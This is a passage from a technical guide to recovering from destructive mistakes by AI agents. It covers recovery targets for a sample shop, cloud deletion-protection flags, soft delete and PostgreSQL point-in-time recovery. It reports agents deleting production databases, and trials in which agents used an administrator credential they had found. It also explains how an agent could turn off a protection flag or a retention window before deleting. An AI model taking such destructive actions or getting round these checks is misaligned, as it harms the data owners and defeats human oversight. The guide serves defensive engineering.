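The shop sets its RPO by estimating what a lost order costs. Staff try to rebuild each one from the payment record and an email to the customer, which takes ten minutes and costs $5. One order in ten can't be rebuilt, and the shop also loses its $20 profit on that order. A lost order therefore costs $7 on average.

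| | Nightly backup | One-hour RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Orders lost in the worst case | 720 | 30 |
| Cost in the worst case | $5,040 | $210 |
| Orders lost on average | 360 | 15 |
| Cost on average | $2,520 | $105 |

The tighter target saves an average of $2,415 per incident. If it costs $40 a month, or $480 a year, it pays for itself as long as an incident happens at least once every five years. The shop doesn't know how often an agent will delete its orders, but it can judge whether once in five years is plausible. It should also check whether the worst case could put it out of business, which the average doesn't show.

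Hourly backups would not quite meet a one-hour RPO. If each backup takes ten minutes, a mistake just before one finishes leaves the shop with the previous copy, which is almost 70 minutes old. To meet the target, the shop would have to start a backup every 50 minutes.

The RTO depends on how much an outage costs and when that cost jumps. If half the customers who find the shop closed buy elsewhere, the shop loses 15 orders and $300 in profit an hour. Its RTO for orders is four hours because after that the warehouse also runs out of printed packing lists, and that day's parcels miss the courier.

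A resource needs a shorter RTO than the resources that depend on it. In the Tuesday example, detection and decision took 1 hour 15 minutes, which leaves 2 hours 45 minutes for restoration. Restoring and checking the database takes 2 hours 15 minutes of that. So if the agent has also destroyed the encryption key, somebody must have a copy ready within 30 minutes of the decision, which is 1 hour 45 minutes after the mistake.

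The finished list for the shop might include these six entries:

| Resource and mistake | Class | Recovery path | RPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished product page; agent overwrites the draft | R1 | Agent restores the previous version, which the editor saves before each change | None lost | 1 day |
| Supplier order; agent orders 500 chains instead of 50 | R2 | Shop cancels for a $15 fee | Not applicable | 24 hours, the supplier's deadline |
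| Orders table; agent deletes every row | R3 | Administrator restores a backup held under separate credentials | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| DNS records; agent deletes them | R3 | Administrator enters them again from the list in version control | None lost | 4 hours |
| Encryption key for the backups; agent destroys the only copy | R4 | None; a second copy held offline would make this R3 | None lost | 1 hour 45 minutes |
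| Customer addresses; agent emails them to a stranger | R4 | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The nightly backup misses the RPO. The shop also has no second copy of the key, so it can't count on meeting its targets for the key until it makes one. For an hour after the DNS records are corrected, other networks may still treat the shop's address as missing, so the administrator may have to correct the records within three hours of the mistake to meet the recovery target.

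### Whether an agent may take reversible actions alone

The case for letting an agent act without approval is economic. If it can undo a mistake exactly and cheaply, paying a person to review every such action may cost more than the mistakes would. Jarmak also notes that a stream of nearly identical requests trains people to approve by reflex. Leaving out the harmless requests should make the rest easier to take seriously.

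One objection is that a team that assumes it can recover will become careless. It may give the agent wider access, watch it less and put off checking the backups. The assumption can be wrong, as it was for Grigorev, but it is harder to establish that it makes people careless. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving to watching. Watching would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. None of these figures shows whether the users were counting on a backup.

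The objection can be answered by defining "reversible" more strictly. Waghmare and Sufi argue that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act autonomously. They require a saved earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified way of doing so, protection for work that others have done since, and no irreversible outside effects. Their tests show why verification matters. They had rated a tool for saving changes in Git, a version-control system, as R1, with a documented command to undo it. When the save completed a merge of two versions, the command restored the files but not the record that a merge was in progress.

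Under this rule, a team must name a recovery path for each action and have somebody test it, and the agent loses permission to take that action when the saved copy is missing. This answers most of the objection, but a path that somebody verified in March can be broken by June, and a draft that the agent overwrites 300 times is tedious to sort out even if each change is reversible.

The benefit may also be smaller than the economic argument implies. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless benchmark runs by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often their gate would have required approval. The total was 1,904 requests, nine more than under a simple baseline rule that separates reading from writing, because the gate also treats some web visits as possible disclosures. Simulated backup copies removed only one of those requests. In the shop's list, only the unpublished product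 page qualifies for changes by the agent without approval.

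## Deletion and termination protection flags

The bicycle shop's list covers an agent that empties the orders table, but the agent's cloud login may also be able to delete the whole database server. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure each offer a setting that blocks such a deletion until someone turns the setting off. It is usually called deletion protection on a database and termination protection on a server. Azure uses a separate object called a lock. Of the six public cases, only PocketOS and DataTalks.Club are known to have started with a control-plane deletion, the kind these settings can stop.

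### What happens when a delete call arrives

On RDS, AWS's managed database service, a delete call fails while the flag is on. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that the owner must first turn the flag off by modifying the instance, which causes no outage. The web console also makes users type "delete me" to confirm a deletion. The command line has no such step, so for an agent the flag may be the only obstacle. In Aurora, AWS's clustered database, the flag applies to the cluster, and AWS's *deletionProtection* warns that a caller can still delete individual instances within it.

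A user who tried to terminate a protected instance on EC2, AWS's server rental service, got an error that it "may not be terminated. Modify its 'disableApiTermination' instance attribute and try again" (Plemmons, *Disable_api_termination not honored on destroy of AWS EC2 instance*, HashiCorp forum). This message helps administrators, but an agent could also follow it to remove the protection and terminate the instance.

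AWS's *Change instance termination protection* lists several cases in which the EC2 flag doesn't prevent termination. A shutdown command run inside a protected server terminates it if the owner has configured it to terminate on shutdown. AWS's automatic scaling can also terminate a protected server. A request to terminate several servers can partly succeed. Suppose an agent asks AWS to terminate four servers, two in each of two availability zones (separate locations within a region), and one server in the second zone is protected. AWS terminates both servers in the first zone and neither in the second, but reports that the request failed. An agent that relies on that report may wrongly tell its user that no servers were terminated.

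CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, manages resources in groups called stacks. AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* states that an attempt to delete a protected stack fails and leaves the stack unchanged. Stacks nested inside it are also protected, but an update to the outer stack can still delete a nested one. The protection applies only to deleting stacks, so a direct call to delete a database in the stack succeeds unless the database has its own flag.

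Google's managed database service, Cloud SQL, also rejects a call to delete an instance while the instance's flag is on. But Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* says that a caller can still stop the instance, delete one of its backups, or delete the entire project that contains it. A new read replica doesn't inherit the flag, so the owner has to set it separately.

An Azure delete lock covers a resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, and anything added to the group later inherits it. According to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*, the lock overrides every user's permissions. If one resource in a group has a lock, Azure won't delete any of the group, which prevents the partial deletion that can happen on EC2.

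### Defaults

Whether a new resource is protected depends on how it was created. When AWS introduced the RDS flag, the console turned it on only for databases created with the "production" option, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). The console now turns it on for every new instance, but the API still leaves it off. Terraform leaves it off too, according to *Data loss vulnerability from disabled deletion protection on RDS instances*, a page from Sourcery, a company that sells code review.

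| Resource | Protected by default? | What a caller needs to turn protection off |
|---|---|---|
| RDS database | Yes in the console; no through the API; no in Terraform, according to Sourcery | Permission to modify the database |
| EC2 server | No | Permission to modify the server's attributes |
| CloudFormation stack | No | A separate permission for this setting |
| Cloud SQL instance | Yes in the console and Terraform; otherwise no | Permission to update the instance |
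| Azure resource | No, unless it inherits a lock | A separate permission for locks |

Agents mostly work through the command line, the API or Terraform, so a database an agent creates on AWS will probably have no deletion protection unless somebody asks for it.

Google's APIs generally leave deletion protection off by default so that existing programs keep working. Terraform, however, can delete a database that nobody meant to delete, because some settings can't be changed on an existing resource. To change one, Terraform destroys the resource and creates a new one. *Deletion behaviors*, Google Cloud's guidance for developers of its Terraform provider (the plug-in that connects Terraform to Google's services), therefore recommends protection by default for new resource types that could lose data permanently.

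The guidance also says that one resource can have two protection fields, one stored by the API and one only in Terraform. The Terraform-only field does not prevent deletion when an agent uses Google's command-line tool. An owner who relies on the default should therefore check that *deletionProtectionEnabled* is true on the instance itself.

### Terraform's prevent_destroy

Terraform also has a protection rule of its own, which works with any provider:

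```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # size, engine and other settings
  deletion_protection = true

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

The *deletion_protection* line turns on the RDS flag, which AWS stores and enforces. The *prevent_destroy* line affects only Terraform, which draws up a plan before changing anything. With this line in place, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database. The line has no effect on an agent that calls AWS directly.

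The protection disappears if somebody removes the resource block from the configuration. Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to tidy up the Terraform files, and the agent removes the block above because no other file refers to it. The next time somebody applies the configuration, this happens:

1. Terraform finds the orders database in its state file but not in the configuration.
2. It concludes that the owner no longer wants the database and plans to destroy it.
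3. It finds no *prevent_destroy* rule, because the rule was inside the block that the agent removed.
4. It asks AWS to delete the database. AWS refuses if the RDS flag is still on.

The *lifecycle reference* from HashiCorp, Terraform's maker, confirms that Terraform doesn't record *prevent_destroy* in the state file, so the old state file that Grigorev's agent used couldn't have contained it. The setting would have helped only if the configuration in use still contained the database's block.

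Google's Terraform-only field works differently. According to *google_sql_database_instance*, the documentation for an older version of Google's provider, users must set the field to false and apply that change before they can destroy the instance. The apply writes the new value to the state file, so the protection should survive the removal of the block, although it still prevents only deletions made through Terraform.

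The cloud provider's flag does not always stop Terraform either. In Plemmons's test, *terraform destroy* terminated the same EC2 instance that could not be terminated from the console or the command line. Terraform must have turned the flag off first. According to a reply in the thread, some users want this behaviour because they see the flag as protection against every tool except Terraform. Plemmons also found that Terraform could not destroy a protected load balancer. The behaviour therefore varied by resource, and it may have changed since then. The AWS provider for Pulumi, a similar tool, has a *forceDestroy* option, off by default, that destroys an instance despite its flag. Owners can check their own version by running the destroy command on a protected scratch server.

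### Commands that pass through a protected database

Deletion protection covers only the control plane, so it doesn't stop an agent that has the database password:

```bash
aws rds delete-db-instance \
    --db-instance-identifier shop-prod --skip-final-snapshot
# AWS refuses: deletion protection is on

psql "$PROD_URL" -c "TRUNCATE orders;"
# succeeds: every order is gone
```

DROP TABLE and a DELETE without a condition would also succeed. The flag would not have stopped the shop's mass DELETE on Tuesday, nor would it have helped the Supabase developer, whose agent reset the tables through a database connection.

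Even Azure's stricter read-only lock doesn't protect the rows in a database. Microsoft gives the example of a locked database server on which users can still create, update and delete data. An agent can try to delete an Azure file share through either the control plane or the data plane, but the lock blocks only the control-plane call.

### Two calls instead of one

The other limit is that an identity allowed to modify a resource can usually turn its flag off. On RDS, the whole deletion then takes two commands:

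```bash
aws rds modify-db-instance \
    --db-instance-identifier shop-prod --no-deletion-protection

aws rds delete-db-instance \
    --db-instance-identifier shop-prod --skip-final-snapshot
```

Cloud SQL works the same way:

```bash
gcloud sql instances patch shop-prod --no-deletion-protection
gcloud sql instances delete shop-prod
```

The extra call still helps prevent honest mistakes. An agent that believes it is deleting a staging server may reconsider when the provider replies that the server is protected, particularly if staging servers are never protected. A single call deleted PocketOS's volume, and a refusal would at least have given the agent a reason to check which volume it had named.

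The flag is much weaker against an agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle. There seems to be no documented case of an agent switching off one of these flags to finish a task, but it would not be surprising. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, some agents used an administrator credential they had found. Turning off a flag takes less initiative than that, especially when the error message names the setting to change.

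### Making the flag hold

The owner can make the flag much stronger by denying the agent the call that turns it off. On AWS, the shop could attach this statement to the agent's identity:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
    "rds:ModifyDBCluster",
    "ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute",
    "cloudformation:UpdateTerminationProtection"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

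An explicit denial on AWS overrides any permission the identity has. But the first three actions cover much more than the flag, so an agent with this policy can't resize the database either. An operations agent that needs to resize it would have to ask a person or use a small service that accepts only a new size. On CloudFormation and Azure, the denial blocks fewer other operations because changing the protection requires a separate permission. Azure's Owner and User Access Administrator roles include that permission, so an agent should have neither role.

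Cloud SQL separates the calls by role. Its Editor role can turn the flag off, but Google Cloud's *Delete instances* says that by default only the Cloud SQL Admin and Owner roles can delete an instance. An agent with the Editor role therefore can't delete the instance, but it can leave it unprotected against someone else's mistake.

The shop should also deny the agent permission to make the delete call. The flag is still useful because the denial applies only to the identity that has it, and the agent may act through another, such as the deployment system's. In that case, the agent still has to make one more call, to turn off the flag, before it can delete the server. This protection is modest, but it may be enough to stop a command sent to the wrong server.

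The owner should also have an alert for any change to the flag. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* is a ready-made rule that searches AWS's activity log for successful changes of the RDS flag to false. It excludes changes made through Terraform or Pulumi, presumably because these are often routine. Grigorev's agent used Terraform, so the rule would have missed the change if the agent had turned off a flag that way. A team whose agents use Terraform should remove that exclusion for production databases.

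An alert will rarely arrive in time to prevent the deletion, because an agent can delete the resource a few seconds after turning off the flag. But it helps people discover the deletion sooner, and notice when somebody has turned off a flag for maintenance and forgotten to turn it back on.

Elastic's rule can't find a database that never had protection, because there is no change to detect. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* check marks any RDS instance without the flag as non-compliant, so it would catch databases that agents create through the API with the default setting.

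### What the flags cost, and how many owners use them

Deletion protection gets in the way whenever deletion is routine. Automated tests often create a database or service, use it for a few minutes and delete it, and the deletion fails if the flag is on. A University of Cambridge development team noted that Google's Terraform provider protects some services by default and that the team's tests needed the setting to be false.

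People respond by automating the removal of these flags. *Switch off disable_api_termination on a bunch of ec2s in a terraform file* (Blake-, 2021) gives a short script that changes the EC2 flag from true to false in every Terraform file whose name matches a pattern, then applies the result. The author explains that protected servers are hard to remove when the time comes. The script would also unprotect any production server whose file matched the pattern. An agent that finds such a script in a repository may reasonably take it for the team's normal procedure.

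The better solution is to protect only production. *deletion_protection* can take its value from a variable that names the environment, so one configuration can serve both production and non-production environments. This is harder with *prevent_destroy*, which accepts only a literal true or false. It also blocks the destroy command for the whole configuration, and HashiCorp recommends using it sparingly.

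Azure's locks can have worse side effects. Azure Backup keeps at most 18 restore points for a virtual machine and deletes old ones to make room. Microsoft warns that backups fail if an administrator puts a delete lock on the resource group that holds the restore points, because the service can't delete the old ones. After adding a lock, the owner should check that the next few backups succeed.

No published figures seem to exist on how many production databases have deletion protection, either in public repositories or in cloud accounts. The defaults are a poor substitute, because they show how a database starts out but not what its owner did later. An owner can at least get the figure for their own account. On AWS, this command lists every RDS instance in the current region and whether its flag is on:

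```bash
aws rds describe-db-instances \
    --query 'DBInstances[*].[DBInstanceIdentifier,DeletionProtection]' \
    --output table
```

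## Soft delete and delayed deletion

Deletion protection makes a provider refuse a delete call. With soft delete, the provider accepts the call but postpones the destruction, so the owner can still cancel the deletion. This helps even when an agent has every permission it needs to delete the resource, if somebody notices in time.

### What happens between the delete and the purge

A soft delete marks data as deleted and hides it from ordinary reads. The data stays on disk until the retention window ends, when a purge job destroys it.

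Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps for a volume that a customer deletes in Railway's dashboard:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor login, asks for the second factor.
2. It writes a time 48 hours ahead into the *deletedAt* field of the volume's record.
3. It emails the administrators, who can cancel the deletion.
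4. A background process waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to pass.
5. If somebody cancels, the process clears the field and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data on disk.

### Files in object storage

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, can keep every version of a file if the owner turns versioning on. A delete call that names only the file then adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* warns that a call that also names a version destroys that version permanently:

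```bash
aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-files --key invoice-1
# adds a delete marker; the invoice is still stored

aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-files --key invoice-1 \
    --version-id "$MARKER_ID"
# removes the marker, so the invoice is visible again

aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-files --key invoice-1 \
    --version-id "$INVOICE_VERSION_ID"
# destroys that version of the invoice
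```

The same command either restores the invoice or destroys it, depending on the ID, so an agent trying to undo its own deletion could destroy the invoice instead. The AWS page also has sample Python code that destroys all versions of a file. The code selects files by the start of their names, so running it on *invoice-1* would also destroy *invoice-10*.

S3 has no built-in retention window, so old versions stay until somebody deletes them or a lifecycle rule removes them by age. Suspending versioning weakens this protection. According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, a plain delete then removes any version whose ID is "null", the ID S3 gives to files uploaded while versioning is off.

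Google Cloud turns on soft delete for new storage buckets, covering both deleted and overwritten files. During the retention window, users can only list or restore a deleted file. Changing the window affects only later deletions, so an agent can't delete a file and then shorten its window. But it could first set the window to zero, wait up to 30 seconds for the change to take effect, and then delete the file. Deleting the project also makes its files unrecoverable, so Google recommends blocking project deletion with a lien or keeping copies in another project.

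Azure Blob Storage has one soft-delete setting for files and another for the containers that hold them, but neither helps if somebody deletes the whole storage account. The web portal turns on soft delete for files in a new account. Microsoft notes that PowerShell, its command-line tool, leaves it off, so files in an account that an agent creates with PowerShell are unprotected by default.

### Secrets and encryption keys

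Azure Key Vault stores passwords and encryption keys and keeps deleted ones recoverable for a set period. Nobody can turn this off or change the period after creating the vault. However, a caller with purge permission can make a second call that destroys the deleted password or key immediately. Purge protection, which is off by default, blocks that call until the period ends.

Terraform users have a particular reason to turn on purge protection, because destroying a vault with Terraform also purges it by default, according to HashiCorp's guide for developers of the Azure provider. If an agent ran Terraform's destroy command on Azure, as Grigorev's did on AWS, the waiting period would not help unless purge protection was on or the owner had changed this default. Recovering a vault doesn't restore its role assignments, which determine who can use it. The bicycle shop might have to recreate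 them before its website could read the database password again.

AWS requires a waiting period before it deletes an encryption key. It disables the key immediately, and the owner can set an alarm for any attempt to use it during the wait. The alarm may not go off right away, because some services can keep working until they next need the key. If an agent schedules the shop's backup key for deletion at 14:00, the first attempt to use it may be the backup at 02:00.

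The caller chooses the waiting period, but the owner can use an AWS policy condition to rule out short ones. Once the period ends, nobody can recreate a symmetric key, the kind that both encrypts and decrypts, even from the original key material. In the shop's list, losing the only copy of the backup key was irreversible (R4). If the key were kept in AWS's key service, an agent's deletion of it would be R3, as long as an administrator cancelled the deletion in time.

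Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes a similar delay. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, the owner can set the delay only when creating the key, and it can be as short as 24 hours for most keys. The shop should therefore check the delay on any key that an agent creates.

### Database tables

Snowflake, a data warehouse (a database for analysis), has an UNDROP command that restores a deleted table. Users can also query a table as it stood before a particular statement, which lets them recover rows removed by a mistaken DELETE, according to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*. When the Time Travel period ends, the data moves to Fail-safe storage for seven more days. Snowflake's *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* says that only Snowflake can recover data from there, and that it doesn't guarantee success. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse,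 also lets users restore deleted tables. Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe* gives the period as seven days by default, with a minimum of two.

PostgreSQL and MySQL have no UNDROP command. Developers often add a *deleted_at* column to their own tables instead:

```sql
-- "Delete" an order
UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 4711;

-- Every ordinary query leaves deleted orders out
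SELECT * FROM orders WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;

-- A nightly job destroys what is older than 30 days
DELETE FROM orders WHERE deleted_at < now() - interval '30 days';
```

Soft delete works only if every program follows the convention. A sales report that omits the filter will include deleted orders, and an agent with the database password can run a real DELETE, as the shop's agent did on Tuesday. The shop can prevent such a deletion by withholding DELETE, TRUNCATE and ownership of the table from the agent's database account and running the nightly job under a different account.

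The agent could still hide every order by running the UPDATE without its WHERE clause. PostgreSQL's *now()* gives all rows changed in one transaction the same timestamp, so the shop could find those rows and clear *deleted_at*. But this would also restore orders deleted earlier, because the UPDATE would have overwritten their original deletion dates. The shop could prevent this by letting the agent mark only rows where *deleted_at* is still empty, so that clearing the timestamp would restore only the orders the agent had just hidden.

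The services differ in how long they wait and in whether a caller can avoid the wait:

| Service | On by default? | Window | How a caller can still destroy the data sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS S3 versioning | No | No limit unless a rule sets one | Delete the named version |
| Google Cloud Storage | Yes | 7 days; adjustable from 7 to 90 | Delete the project |
| Microsoft Azure Blob Storage | In the portal, but not in PowerShell | 1 to 365 days | Delete the storage account, or a container without its own soft delete |
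| Microsoft Azure Key Vault | Yes | 90 days; 7 to 90 at creation | Purge, unless purge protection is on |
| AWS encryption keys | Always | 30 days; 7 to 30 | No direct way |
| Google Cloud encryption keys | Always | 30 days; 1 to 120 for most keys, set at creation | No direct way |
| Snowflake tables | Yes | 1 day; up to 90 on the Enterprise edition | Set the table's window to zero before dropping it |

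### Railway's two ways of deleting a volume

Before PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, Railway delayed volume deletions by 48 hours if they were made through the dashboard, but not if they were made through the API. Abdelwahab's simplified code suggests how such a gap can arise. Its delete function destroys a volume immediately unless the caller passes a flag requesting the delay. If a developer adds another way to delete volumes and forgets the flag, those deletions are immediate. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the API call used this function, but making the delay the default would have been safer.

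Another customer was affected before PocketOS. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that, while trying to fix a deployment, they had used the API to delete the wrong one of two volumes, the one holding the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that this was stated in the API documentation, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Customers who knew of the delay only from the dashboard could easily miss this difference, even though it was documented.

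Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions made through the API are now also delayed by 48 hours. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the change.

A volume's data can still be destroyed without the delay. On 7 May another customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), replaced a production database volume and asked for help in *Production Data Loss*. The reply was that the 48-hour delay applies if the customer deleted the volume, but not if the customer wiped it. Destroying data with an SQL command inside the database also avoids the delay, as docrocket-mad found.

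A delay protects data only if it applies to every path to deletion. A team should list those paths for each resource, including the web console, the API, Terraform, expiry rules, wiping, and deletion of the account or project that contains the resource. It should then test each path by deleting data from a scratch resource and restoring it.

A delay can also cover only some resources. AWS has been able to recover deleted server disks since November 2025, according to *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), but only if the owner has created a retention rule. If the rule covers only disks with a certain tag, a disk that an agent creates without that tag has no protection.

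### Choosing the window

Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday and a developer discovers this at 09:00 on Monday. A 48-hour recovery window would have ended 15 hours earlier, at 18:00 on Sunday. Railway's email might alert somebody sooner, but only if an administrator reads it over the weekend.

The window has to cover the longest time the deletion could go unnoticed, plus the time it takes to decide what to do:

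retention window > longest detection time + decision time

If Monday is a public holiday, detection takes 87 hours. If the shop's office closes at 18:00 on 24 December and reopens at 09:00 on 4 January, detection takes 255 hours, or more than ten days. Google Cloud Storage's default of seven days would be too short for the December closure, but 14 days would be enough.

Some data can be missing for much longer before anyone looks for it. If the shop's accountant opens old invoices once a quarter, a deletion could go unnoticed for 92 days, which is longer than Google's maximum window. A better solution is a daily job that counts the invoices and alerts somebody if the number falls. The 14-day window would then be long enough, even if the alert arrived at the start of the Christmas break and nobody read it until January.

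### Storage costs and quotas

A longer window costs more because the provider charges for the data it keeps:

extra storage = data deleted or overwritten per day × window in days

If the shop replaces a 2 GB stock file every hour, it overwrites 48 GB a day. A seven-day window keeps 336 GB of old copies, and a 90-day window keeps 4,320 GB. At an assumed price of two cents per GB a month, storing the old copies costs about $7 a month with the seven-day window and $86 with the 90-day window. Microsoft bills each deleted file at its full size, even if little changed between copies.

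Microsoft and Google both suggest keeping such files in a separate place with soft delete turned off. The shop would then have to keep anything valuable out of that place. A long retention period also delays the permanent deletion of personal data that the shop may be legally required to erase.

Deleted data can still count towards a quota. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user on the free plan couldn't redeploy a service because its deleted volume took up the allowance, and asked whether they could force the deletion. An agent given the same task would also have a reason to look for a way to force it, so the identity that deploys a team's software shouldn't have permission to purge deleted data.

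### What can shorten the window

An agent may shorten a recovery window without intending to destroy anything. If asked to reduce the S3 bill, it might add a lifecycle rule that deletes old versions of files after a day. The rule also applies to existing versions, so it could delete the only good copy of a file that somebody overwrote last week.

On Snowflake, reducing a table's recovery window from ten days to one puts the older history out of the user's reach. If an agent shortens the window for a schema (a group of tables), tables already dropped from it keep their original window. But dropping an entire schema overrides any different windows set on its tables. On Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage, a new window doesn't affect files that are already deleted.

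Overwriting a file can be more dangerous than deleting it. In Azure storage accounts with a hierarchical namespace, which organises files in real folders, soft delete makes deleted files recoverable but not overwritten ones. An agent that replaces an invoice there with an empty file leaves no recoverable copy, as it would have if it had deleted the invoice. Azure also keeps no copy of an archived file that somebody overwrites.

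### When an agent takes "deleted" as final

After a soft delete on S3, a request for the file returns a 404 error, and ordinary listings leave it out. AWS's *Working with delete markers* notes that the error response includes the header *x-amz-delete-marker: true*. An agent that overlooks the header may conclude that the file is gone and create a new one under the same name.

On S3 this does little harm, because the old version remains stored behind the new one. Google Cloud Storage also keeps the old file, and restoring it may replace the new one, which then becomes soft-deleted itself. Snowflake refuses to restore a table while another has its name, so the owner has to rename the replacement first:

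```sql
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME TO orders_rebuilt;
UNDROP TABLE orders;
```

Azure Blob Storage has different types of file, including one designed for logs. Even with soft delete on, if an agent deletes a log of this type and then creates an ordinary file with the same name, Azure permanently deletes the old log unless versioning is also on.

Reusing the original data can also fail if nobody cancels the deletion. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 describes accidentally deleting a Railway service, recreating it and attaching the old production volume. The database and website were working again, but the volume was still due for permanent deletion on 12 August. An automated reply directed the customer to the restoration link that Railway had emailed when it scheduled the deletion.

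Another team tried to reattach a deleted development volume in July 2026. According to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), the command reported success, but the team couldn't read the files and lost the data. They too had needed to use the emailed link instead.

An agent without access to the administrators' email can't use that link and may not know it exists. If an agent reports that data is gone, an administrator should check the provider's list of deleted items and cancel any pending deletion before letting the agent build a replacement.

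## Restoring a database to a moment before the mistake

Soft delete keeps data that an agent deletes, but it usually doesn't help when an agent overwrites values in a PostgreSQL or MySQL table. Point-in-time recovery (PITR) can bring the old values back by rebuilding the database as it stood at a chosen moment, from a full copy and a log of every later change. It also recovers deleted rows and dropped tables, so it could have brought back the orders the bicycle shop lost on Tuesday. PostgreSQL has offered it since 2005, according to interdb.jp's *Online Backup and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)*.

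Take a larger retailer, whose PostgreSQL database holds 500 GB and handles 20 writes a second. It makes a full copy every night at 02:00. At 14:07:32 one afternoon, an agent tries to correct one customer's address but leaves out the condition:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Mill Road';
-- missing: WHERE id = 8812
```

Every customer now has the same address. Someone in the warehouse notices at 14:50, and the retailer wants to restore the addresses to what they were at 14:07:31.

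### The full copy and the log

PostgreSQL records each change in its write-ahead log (WAL) before applying it, so that it can replay the log after a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how to use the same log for backups. PostgreSQL splits the log into 16 MB files, called segments, and normally keeps only a few, reusing the oldest. So the Railway customer who tried to rebuild a database from the log may have had only recent changes to work from.

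If the owner turns on archiving, PostgreSQL runs a command that copies each finished segment somewhere else before reusing the file:

```ini
# postgresql.conf on the production server
wal_level = replica
archive_mode = on
archive_timeout = 60
archive_command = 'test ! -f "/mnt/archive/%f" && cp "%p" "/mnt/archive/%f"'
```

In the last line, *%p* stands for the segment's path and *%f* for its name. The test prevents the command from overwriting a segment that is already in the archive.

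PITR also needs a base backup, which is a copy of the database's files. The *pg_basebackup* tool makes one while the database is running. Some files change during copying, so the copy is inconsistent at first, but replaying the log corrects this.

A dump made with *pg_dump*, which exports the contents of the tables, can't replace the base backup because PostgreSQL can't replay the log on top of it. If the retailer had only a nightly dump, it could restore the database to 02:00 but would lose more than 12 hours of changes.

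With a base backup and an archive, an administrator can restore the database like this:

1. She sets up a second server with the same version of PostgreSQL and unpacks the 02:00 base backup on it.
2. She adds the settings shown below and creates an empty file called *recovery.signal*, which makes PostgreSQL start in recovery mode.
3. She starts the server. PostgreSQL fetches the segments from the archive in order and repeats the changes in them.
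4. PostgreSQL pauses at the target time. She queries the customers table to check that the old addresses are back.
5. She runs *SELECT pg_wal_replay_resume();* to end the recovery and open the database for writing.

```ini
# postgresql.conf on the second server
restore_command = 'cp "/mnt/archive/%f" "%p"'
recovery_target_time = '2026-11-10 14:07:31+00'
recovery_target_action = 'pause'
```

PostgreSQL can only restore everything on the server together, not a single table. Restoring over the production database would therefore also remove every valid change since 14:07:31. By 14:50 there are about 51,000 of these:

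2,548 seconds × 20 writes per second = 50,960 writes

With a second server, the production database keeps these writes, and staff can merge the old addresses into it afterwards.

A separate machine also avoids a problem with tablespaces, which are directories outside the main data directory where some databases keep tables. The log records the full path of each new tablespace, so replaying the log on the production machine can overwrite the live files at that path.

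### Finding the right stopping point

PostgreSQL compares the recovery target time with the time each transaction committed, which is when its changes became permanent. If the agent sent the UPDATE at 14:07:32 and it took 40 seconds to complete, a target of 14:07:31 is safe but leaves out about 800 valid writes from those 40 seconds. The time in the agent's log may also be wrong, because the clocks on the agent's machine and the database server can differ.

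The administrator can avoid both problems by stopping the recovery at a transaction instead of a time. She sets *recovery_target_xid* to the ID of the agent's transaction and turns *recovery_target_inclusive* off, so that PostgreSQL stops just before it. PostgreSQL's documentation calls this option hard to use because no tool identifies the right transaction accurately. However, *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets*, a talk at the PostgreSQL conference pgDay Paris in 2023, recommends *pg_waldump*, which prints the contents of the log. An UPDATE of every customer should be fairly easy to find, because it leaves a long series of changes to one table under one transaction ID.

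It is better to choose a first recovery target that is slightly too early, because replay only moves forward. If PostgreSQL pauses too early, the administrator can shut the server down, set a later target and continue. If it pauses too late, she has to unpack the base backup again and start over.

A team can make the search unnecessary by marking the log before an agent starts a risky task:

```sql
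SELECT pg_create_restore_point('before_agent_task_812');
```

The administrator can then set *recovery_target_name* to that label. The command doesn't copy any data, so it is quick enough to run before every task. It is useful only if the base backup and the archive exist.

After each recovery, PostgreSQL starts a new timeline, a numbered version of the database's history. This keeps the restored database's log from overwriting the original, so the team can still return to the original history if it chose the wrong moment. A later recovery follows the newest timeline in the archive by default, so a team that wants the original must specify it in *recovery_target_timeline*. Log segment names give the timeline in hexadecimal, but the setting reads a number as decimal unless it starts with *0x*. For example, a segment whose name begins with 00000011 belongs to timeline 17, and entering 11 would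 select timeline 11 instead.

### What determines the RPO and the restore time

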